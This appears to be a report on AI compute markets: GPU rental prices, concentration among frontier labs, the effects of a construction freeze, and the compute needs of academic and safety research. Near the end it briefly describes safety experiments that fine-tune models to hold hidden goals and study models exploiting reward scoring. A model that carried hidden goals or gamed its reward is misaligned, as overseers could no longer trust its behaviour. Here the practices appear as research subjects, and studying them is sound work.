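A small project's cost estimate can depend more on which price index it uses than on several months of price rises. In the week when the index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74, the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53. Sarı put the on-demand median at $3.92 by early November. Renting eight H100s for 90 days would cost about $47,000 at $2.74 and $68,000 at $3.92.

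These indices measure different things, as EconoTimes notes of the two October figures. The lower one gives more weight to large rentals, and the higher one is the middle of 36 advertised rates. A small team that pays the advertised rate should budget closer to the higher figure.

Contract length also affects price. Sarı's median price for H100s reserved for a longer period was $3.26 an hour, $0.66 below the on-demand median. But the two medians come from different sets of providers, so they don't show what discount any one provider offers. The index also leaves out the privately negotiated contracts through which large customers get most of their chips.

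The same model of chip can come with very different services. Sarı found H200s for as little as $2.09 an hour at a provider called Beam and as much as $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. The cheapest listing may lack the networking, storage or support that a project needs, or be out of stock. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 percent of H100 listings, 15 percent of B200 listings and 10 percent of B300 listings.

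Ornn's prices for completed rentals are higher than the posted medians for all three chips in the table, which may be partly because some chips listed at low prices are out of stock. The posted index still includes those prices, while Ornn's includes only chips that customers rented.

A price index can stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite H100 index that combines market prices with its contract surveys and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84, while the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent and on-demand chips sold out. Because posted prices rarely change, chip availability is often a better guide to the short-term market than price.

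Two indices showed B200 rental prices rising over the three months to early December, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. Ornn's index rose 40 percent, from $6.38 to $8.92, and SemiAnalysis's rose 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62.

### Small clusters become cheaper

In late November, SpaceX cut the hourly rent per chip for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to $15.50 to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis reported the cut in a note to clients, and the details appear in SpaceX资讯. The new price was about the same as the bulk rate for customers such as Anthropic and Google, so before the cut small customers had been paying roughly 25 to 55 percent more per chip than the largest ones.

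That difference is some of the most direct evidence that the shortage had hurt small buyers more than large ones. It is also evidence that their disadvantage can shrink quickly, since SemiAnalysis had seen rents still rising only a few weeks earlier. Even at the reduced rate, eight Blackwell chips would cost about $173,000 to $207,000 for 90 days, although they would do more work than eight H100s.

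Musk said on November 28 that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters. SpaceX's average rent was still going up, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). In early December, the investor Gavin Baker said companies seeking at least 1,024 chips couldn't find enough even if they offered more than November prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

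A cluster of 2,000 chips would fit both descriptions, so size alone can't explain the split. The other difference is the network, because training one large model across many servers requires fast links between them, while many smaller jobs can run on separate servers. An eight-chip project usually fits inside one server and should benefit from the lower prices. A university group that wanted to train a model on 1,024 connected chips would still compete with AI companies. Both men have an interest in strong demand, Musk as a seller of compute and Baker as an early investor in Nvidia.

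Some of the newly available supply came from AI startups that had rented more servers than they needed and were trying to pass them on, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. A new American rule against supplying remote compute to Chinese companies also freed some chips for other customers. The chief executive of one neocloud put the amount at perhaps 1 gigawatt, too little to cause a glut.

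It is unclear how long the relief will last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Сизов, however, reports that Ornn's head of markets described only a single dip in the on-demand market, around the time of the new rule, and that the research firm Silicon Data had found no sign of weaker demand. Businesses' spending on tokens suggests a pause more than a collapse. Among Ramp's customers, it grew by less than 2 percent in October, but in mid-November it was 12 percent higher than a month earlier.

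Lower rents can also reduce the supply that small buyers will have later. Smaller neoclouds often lack long contracts with large customers, so they depend on short rentals and older chips. Many borrow against their chips, and when rents fall, lenders will lend less against each chip. Credit was already tightening in November. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to record lows, and the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, had said that it would not lend to AI cloud startups with heavy capital needs. If smaller neoclouds buy fewer chips, a researcher who wants only eight may have fewer places to rent them.

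Large laboratories can help small buyers by giving up their old chips. In November, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its contract for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate, according to SpaceX资讯. Musk insists that Anthropic wants to rent more compute overall. Both can be true if Anthropic is replacing old chips with new ones.

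A national construction ban could interrupt this process. Without new data centers to move into, laboratories would have more reason to renew their contracts for older chips, as they did in the spring. If the ban allowed companies to put new chips in existing buildings, those chips would take the space and electricity that older chips use now, and small buyers could lose the chips they can best afford.

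## Whether leading laboratories slow down

The leading laboratories could respond to a freeze on compute by taking over chips that other people use now, but only while enough of those chips remained. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing altogether, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep up their recent growth for a little over a year at most, and the cost would probably slow them sooner.

### Who owns compute and who uses it

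Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimates draw on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and they miss some owners.

Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated while capacity was growing rapidly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Restrictions are therefore not the only possible cause of concentration, and fast construction does not prevent it. These figures fit AI Now's account of the boom.

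The amount of compute a company owns can differ from the amount its AI laboratory uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Google rents much of its compute to cloud customers, and Google and Meta both need a lot of compute to choose which ads and posts people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the top laboratories were using at the end of 2025. It gives compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

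| Laboratory | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five laboratories add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. The number of chips running worldwide is also uncertain, because new chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of those were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The five laboratories would have been using 38 percent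 of the running total with a three-month delay and 51 percent with a six-month delay. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent.

The estimate for OpenAI is firmer than the one for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centers could draw, whereas the Anthropic figure comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Counting that compute differently could change either company's total by 10 to 25 percent.

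OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. His forecast assumes that construction speeds up every year, so the two leaders could hold most of the compute without any freeze.

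### What a total freeze would do

Epoch AI illustrates the trend with two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

If the world's total compute stopped growing and the leading laboratories still quadrupled theirs, their share would reach 80 percent in one year. The table compares the two cases, starting from 100 units of compute.

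| | Laboratories, no freeze | Everyone else, no freeze | Laboratories, freeze | Everyone else, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| After one year | 80 | 220 | 80 | 20 |
| After two years | 320 | 580 | at most 100 | possibly nothing |

In the first year of the freeze, the laboratories lose no compute, while everyone else loses three-quarters of theirs. Everyone else also misses a year of growth, so they have 20 units instead of 220. Critics of a moratorium warn about this result.

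In the second year, however, the laboratories can increase their compute by at most 25 percent, even if they take every remaining chip. They end the year with less than a third of the compute they would have had without the freeze.

Frontier laboratories' headroom is the compute they don't yet use but could take over. Two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of total compute and quadruple their use every year run out of headroom in about 14 months. If all five laboratories in the earlier table grew that fast, starting with 38 percent, they would run out in about eight months. A later freeze would also slow the laboratories sooner after it began, because they would already have more of the total.

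### Why they would probably take less

Buying three-quarters of everyone else's compute would be extremely expensive. If everyone else has a fixed budget, like the buyers with an elasticity of 1 in the earlier example, the price would have to quadruple before they gave up that much. Even if the laboratories kept paying the old price for the 20 units they already had, their bill would be 13 times as high. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so its bill would exceed $500 billion a year.

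A fourfold increase in the bill is more realistic, since Anthropic's spending has been growing at that rate. On the same assumptions, the two laboratories would then have about 54 units after a year. Their compute would grow 2.7-fold instead of fourfold, so the freeze would slow them from the start. Everyone else would still lose more than 40 percent of their compute, leaving them with 46 units.

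Existing contracts would slow the takeover further. Epoch AI notes that customers have contracted for much of the remaining compute for years to come, though a laboratory can sometimes buy them out. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A rival with a strong laboratory of its own may be less willing to sell. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million AI chips and kept no right to take them back. SemiAnalysis called this a structural mistake that left Google short of compute for its own models, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026).

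The laboratories' contracts would protect the compute they already have, but not necessarily the compute they have ordered. Anthropic has committed to $517 billion of compute and OpenAI to $750 billion, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualized spending, so much of the money must be for capacity not yet delivered. A construction ban could stop suppliers from delivering it.

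A real ban would also be less complete than the freeze in the table, because some sites abroad or already under way could still open. If the world total rose from 100 units to 150 in the first year, the laboratories could grow from 20 units to 80 while everyone else's share fell only from 80 units to 70.

Companies could also put newer chips in existing buildings, if the rules allowed it. Patel says the newest generation delivers three to five times as much performance per watt as the one before. Epoch AI's specifications imply a smaller gain, about 1.8-fold in peak speed per watt, from the H100 to Nvidia's later GB200. If companies replaced the chips that use half of their power, total compute would rise by 40 percent with a 1.8-fold gain and by 150 percent with a fourfold gain. Without a freeze, total compute has been rising by about 230 percent a year.

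### Getting more from the same chips

A laboratory that can't get more chips can move some of the ones it has from serving users to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. If it stopped serving users entirely, it could double its research compute once, which equals six months' growth at its recent pace. It would also lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips, so it would more likely move only part of the compute that serves users. Anthropic has less to move, because most of its compute spending in 2025 already went to research and training.

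A laboratory could also put more of its research compute into one large training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so its largest run could have grown severalfold without new chips. But the laboratory would then run fewer experiments and discover less about how to train the next model.

Better software around an existing model can also help, such as tools that let it run code, look things up and check its work. If a model solves a task half the time and a program can reliably check the answer, allowing a second independent attempt would raise the success rate to 75 percent and at most double the compute.

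The largest gains would probably come from better algorithms, which let a laboratory train an equally capable model with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37.

If a laboratory's algorithms improve 3.5-fold each year and its number of chips quadruples, the combined gain is 14-fold a year. If the number of chips stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the laboratory would need a little over two years to make the progress it now makes in one.

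### How far better algorithms depend on compute

Algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and those experiments need chips too.

Whitfill and colleagues built a mathematical model of this dependence. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, developed this measure for software tasks. In the model, a laboratory's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Efficiency improves faster when the laboratory runs more experiments, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the long run, these assumptions give:

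**growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

The growth rates are logarithmic. The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so doubling training compute raises the time horizon by about 37 percent. λ measures how much additional experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The 1 inside the parentheses represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of additional experiments.

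Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. If the laboratory keeps hiring researchers at the usual rate, the reduction is about 45 percent instead. By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth of compute would eventually remove about 90 percent of the growth in the time horizon. The reduction would be gradual because experiments on the existing chips would still improve algorithms, though more slowly each year.

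Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for inefficient training.

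The test supports the link between training compute and capability. It doesn't show how much finding better algorithms depends on experiments, which matters more for a long freeze. The model also assumes that compute, rather than labor, limits research, so it excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on the same chips.

Under OpenAI's spending projections, its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that this slowdown would delay an AI system that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. These dates are already outdated because the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown faster since, but the proportional relationship between compute and progress does not depend on them.

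Other researchers expected a milder slowdown. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives labor a larger role in its model. In that model, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as much coding labor only about doubles research productivity because coders still have to wait for experiments.

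One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In a spring 2026 run of the AI Futures Project's model, the Automated Coder milestone arrived in 2030 without a freeze on the growth of compute for training and experiments. A freeze at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039, while a freeze at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, to March 2031. A freeze leaves existing chips running, so it does little to delay a milestone that is already close.

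In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project now expect that a company could replace all its human AI researchers with AI at some point in 2027. They base this largely on recent work by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

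If they are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would have an effect closer to that of the 2029 freeze in the spring run. But their model had also given the acceleration less than a 4 percent chance, and they have only preliminary explanations for the error. AI labor may depend less on new compute than the model assumed. Even so, AI systems that do research also need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply would have to divide it between running those systems and running their experiments.

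### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

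In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay of its pretraining run postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure would be slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep experimenting and finding better algorithms during the delay, and can use its existing models to help.

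Another proposal is for companies to wait before using each new model in their own AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The table compares the forecasts, which all rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling. The figures for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

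| Measure | What it delays | Forecast delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
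| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A waiting period delays progress more than the pretraining pause because it applies to every new model. But Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's forecast, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor in six weeks without much changing when someone develops a dangerous system. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company has given up. One commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic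 had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

The forecast of 2 to 3 days is poor evidence about a construction ban, because Anthropic kept all its chips and its competitors kept growing. A ban on new capacity would affect every laboratory at once and leave each with fewer chips for both experiments and pretraining. The effect would also grow for as long as the ban lasted, whereas Anthropic can start its pretraining run in January.

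Anthropic has argued that laboratories should act together. In a report summarized by Fudan University, it said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, because competitors would overtake it. A joint pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

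In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead asks for legislation that slows all frontier developers.

### The first year of a freeze and the years after it

The critics are roughly right about the first year of a worldwide freeze. The leading laboratories would slow down a little, while everyone else would lose a large part of their compute. The laboratories could still double or triple their compute by using capacity that had gone to other users, and many of the models they released would rely on research from before the freeze.

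From the second year, it is much harder to argue that a freeze barely slows the leaders. They would have few chips left to take, and they could move compute from serving users to research only once. Progress in algorithms would also begin to slow, because compute for experiments had stopped growing. Access would remain concentrated, but the leaders would be much further behind where they would have been without the freeze.

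Some of that slowdown would happen without a freeze. Once the laboratories use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A freeze that began in 2029 might therefore reduce the leaders' growth by less than their recent pace suggests.

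If AI systems can replace human AI researchers in 2027, a freeze that began in January would probably come too late to delay that milestone much, but it could still slow later progress. In the AI Futures Project's spring run, even the 2029 freeze lengthened the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from about 16 months to four years.

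## How much compute outside researchers have and need

A typical academic AI project uses about four GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Four GPUs are enough to study the internals of many open-weight models or run small training experiments, but too few for large-scale reinforcement learning or for training a model with several billion parameters from scratch in a reasonable time. Researchers can test a commercial model over the internet without any GPUs of their own. Universities own most of the chips they use, so a shortage affects them later than researchers who rent.

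### How far universities have fallen behind

The gap between universities and companies is much older than the present shortage. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the world's 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence at major AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning took off. They attributed the widening gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to what they called the "compute divide".

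In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured the same divide across 650 notable models. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated large-scale training since 2017. Singapore's pause on data centers began two years later, so limits on construction are unlikely to explain the decline of academic model-building.

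Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. Still, only around 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

By 2025, universities had almost stopped producing leading models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from that year, of which companies made 87, academia made one, and collaborations between the two made five. The count leaves out people who study models built by others, as most outside safety researchers do.

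The consultancy BCG estimates that about ten universities worldwide can compete with leading companies in developing frontier models. That seems high, given the single academic model of 2025. The largest academic computing commitment in American history is $457 million over ten years, for a facility at the University of Texas at Austin. By BCG's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were on track to spend about $785 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, an average of more than $500 million a day each. At that rate, one of these companies would spend the Texas commitment in less than a day, not the few weeks that BCG states.

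University computing capacity is growing, but more slowly than that of national laboratories or industry. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, examined more than 50 leading institutions and estimated that university clusters grow about 18 percent a year, compared with 43 percent for national laboratories and 78 percent for industry. At those rates, university capacity would slightly more than double in five years, while industry's would grow about 18-fold.

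The difference in growth is probably larger for AI alone. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, far above 78 percent. Shu and colleagues include company supercomputers in fields such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals, which may explain part of the discrepancy. They leave out cloud credits and any cluster with both fewer than 100 GPUs and less than 100 trillion calculations per second, so their growth rates don't cover the small machines that many research groups rely on.

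Even a rich university has little compute by industry standards. Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the strongest clusters in academia, with roughly 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If each of those GPUs were as fast as an H100, OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 1,600 times the cluster's.

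Universities also differ greatly from one another. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, compared computing research budgets at 146 universities with the highest level of research activity. The median budget was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal program to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million elsewhere. In a separate sample of 57 computing departments and schools, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. An average for all universities therefore doesn't show that researchers at many of them have almost no hardware.

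### What a typical project runs on

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics about the computing power they could use for a single experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for several days. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then the newest chips.

That survey drew only 50 responses from 35 institutions in April 2024, mostly from PhD students who heard about it by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic Slack channels. Allen and Taufer still relied on its figures in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has published a much better survey since.

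A larger study used a different method and also arrived at four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous clusters. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors, whose projects took a median of 123 days.

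Four GPUs running continuously for 123 days would supply about 11,800 GPU-hours, but few groups would get that much. Some academics in the 2024 survey waited two or three days for GPUs on a shared cluster, and longer before conference deadlines.

Published figures also understate how much compute research uses. Only about one paper in six reports how many GPUs were used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often because they had left some experiments out.

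Despite these limits, academics still do research on large models. They were senior authors on 4,851 papers in the full collection, compared with 1,425 for industry. Having more GPUs was only modestly associated with more citations, although total computing speed had a stronger association. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about papers from leading language technology conferences.

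But a collection of accepted papers leaves out experiments that researchers couldn't afford to start. In the 2024 survey, two-thirds of academics rated their satisfaction with their clusters three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

Researchers with too few chips can partly compensate by training for longer and using more efficient software. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academics would need to reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters that its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 days with the best combination of efficiency methods. These estimates are extrapolated from a few timed training steps, so they leave out crashes and failed attempts.

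As models get larger, they soon take too long to train on a few GPUs. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia on four A100s would take 170 days, longer than the median project lasts.

### Why a shortage reaches universities late

In the 2024 survey, 85 percent of academics had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines their institutions owned, so higher cloud prices would not directly affect them.

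Buying servers is usually cheaper than renting them for a group that keeps them busy. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Excluding electricity and staff, buying is cheaper if researchers would otherwise rent the server for more than about 31 percent of those five years.

A shortage affects universities when they replace or expand their clusters. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that, in late 2026, server makers were raising prices by as much as 45 percent months after customers had signed contracts. Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster the size of the Kempner Institute's, which would roughly double the university's AI computing capacity. With the full increase, that money would buy about 760 GPUs instead of 1,100.

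Electricity and cooling can hold up a purchase too. A rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts, but older campus machine rooms were designed for 5 to 15 kilowatts a rack, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026). A university may therefore need construction work before it can switch on new chips, and a construction ban could stop that work.

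Most campus clusters would be well below the federal bill's 20-megawatt threshold. A cluster of 1,100 GPUs would need a little over 2 megawatts, assuming about 2 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly what the largest rental deals imply. Such a cluster would still exceed the limits in Santa Fe County and La Crosse County.

Universities may also be losing some of the protection that owning computers gives them. Growing demand is straining shared supercomputers, and academics are turning to private companies for computing, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). These academics face the same prices and minimum contracts as other small customers.

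### Whether people and data matter more

The best evidence against treating compute as the main obstacle is a survey of American AI researchers from spring and summer 2022, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of the respondents who completed it worked in academia, and most of the rest worked in industry.

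Researchers valued skilled people more than compute. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire someone and a fifth would first buy compute.

They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute. However, 76 percent had revised projects for that reason at least sometimes.

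Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. But an hour on an old desktop chip counts the same as an hour on a much faster one, so the two groups may have had different amounts of computing power. Academics were more likely to say their needs had grown faster than their access.

Researchers who already used a lot of compute changed their plans for lack of it more often than other researchers did. They also worried more about the future, and the academics among them worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may choose topics to suit the hardware they have. One respondent deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute would not block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

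This makes the survey harder to interpret. A researcher who gave up on training models years ago may truthfully say that compute no longer limits their work, even though a shortage of it led them to choose that work. But if many good research questions can be studied with little compute, a shortage harms science less than heavy users' complaints suggest.

The survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gelles and colleagues thought that the high compute demands of foundation models affected only a small minority of researchers. Foundation-model papers then rose from 2 percent of those accepted at the eight conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024, so these demands may affect many more researchers now. But about half of the foundation-model papers studied how to run and use finished models, and only 13 percent dealt with pretraining (training a model from scratch), where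 GPU use was significantly higher.

Skilled people are also scarce. An expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said GPU clusters "by themselves are not enough" without someone who knows how to use them. Companies often hire away technical staff with these skills. Many leaders of AI safety organizations think their field lacks talent more than money.

Good researchers may choose to work where the chips are, so a lack of chips could appear in a survey as a lack of talent. Steven Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University, argues in EDUCAUSE Review that researchers follow infrastructure and students follow researchers. But CSET, the Georgetown University center that ran the 2022 survey, found that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave. Pay may matter more. AI researchers at large technology companies can earn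 $500,000 to more than $2 million a year, while assistant professors have base salaries of $120,000 to $150,000, according to BCG.

### What different safety experiments consume

There is no good survey of compute use in safety research. The closest categories in the study by Hao and colleagues are security and explainable AI. The median security paper used fewer GPUs than the median for other papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few papers of any kind give full figures for the compute they used, so simple arithmetic is a better guide than surveys to the cost of an experiment.

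The computation depends mainly on the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processes:

**GPU-hours ≈ k × parameters × tokens ÷ (calculations per second × 3,600)**

The factor k, the number of calculations per parameter for each token, is about 2 for running a model and 6 for training it. An A100 GPU can do up to 310 trillion calculations a second, and the estimates below assume that software achieves 30 percent of that.

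Researchers who test a model through an API pay for tokens instead of chips. If a team asks a model 1,000 questions, with ten attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, it uses 20 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, that costs $200. Testing agents, which work through long tasks on their own, costs much more. With 200 tasks, five attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt, the bill would be $20,000 at the same price.

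To study a model's internals, researchers run an open-weight model and record the activity inside it. Recording a 70-billion-parameter model as it reads a billion tokens would take about 420 A100-hours, but many questions need far fewer tokens. In the 2024 survey, 57 percent of academics used GPUs to analyze models.

**Fine-tuning a model to have a flaw.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Safety researchers use it to give a model a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then test whether their methods can find the flaw. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 12.5 A100-hours. A careful study would need many versions, but 50 runs would take only about 630 A100-hours.

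**Training small models from scratch.** According to timings by Khandelwal and colleagues, training one 160-million-parameter model takes 336 A100-hours, so training 30 of them would take about 10,000 A100-hours. Training a single 6.9-billion-parameter model takes nearly 15,000.

**Reinforcement learning at scale.** The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers need such experiments to study how models learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. The model has to generate its own training material, which raises k, the number of operations per parameter per token, to about 8. With 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each, 10,000 tokens per attempt and ten passes through the tasks, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 27,000 A100-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because chips work less efficiently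 when they generate text.

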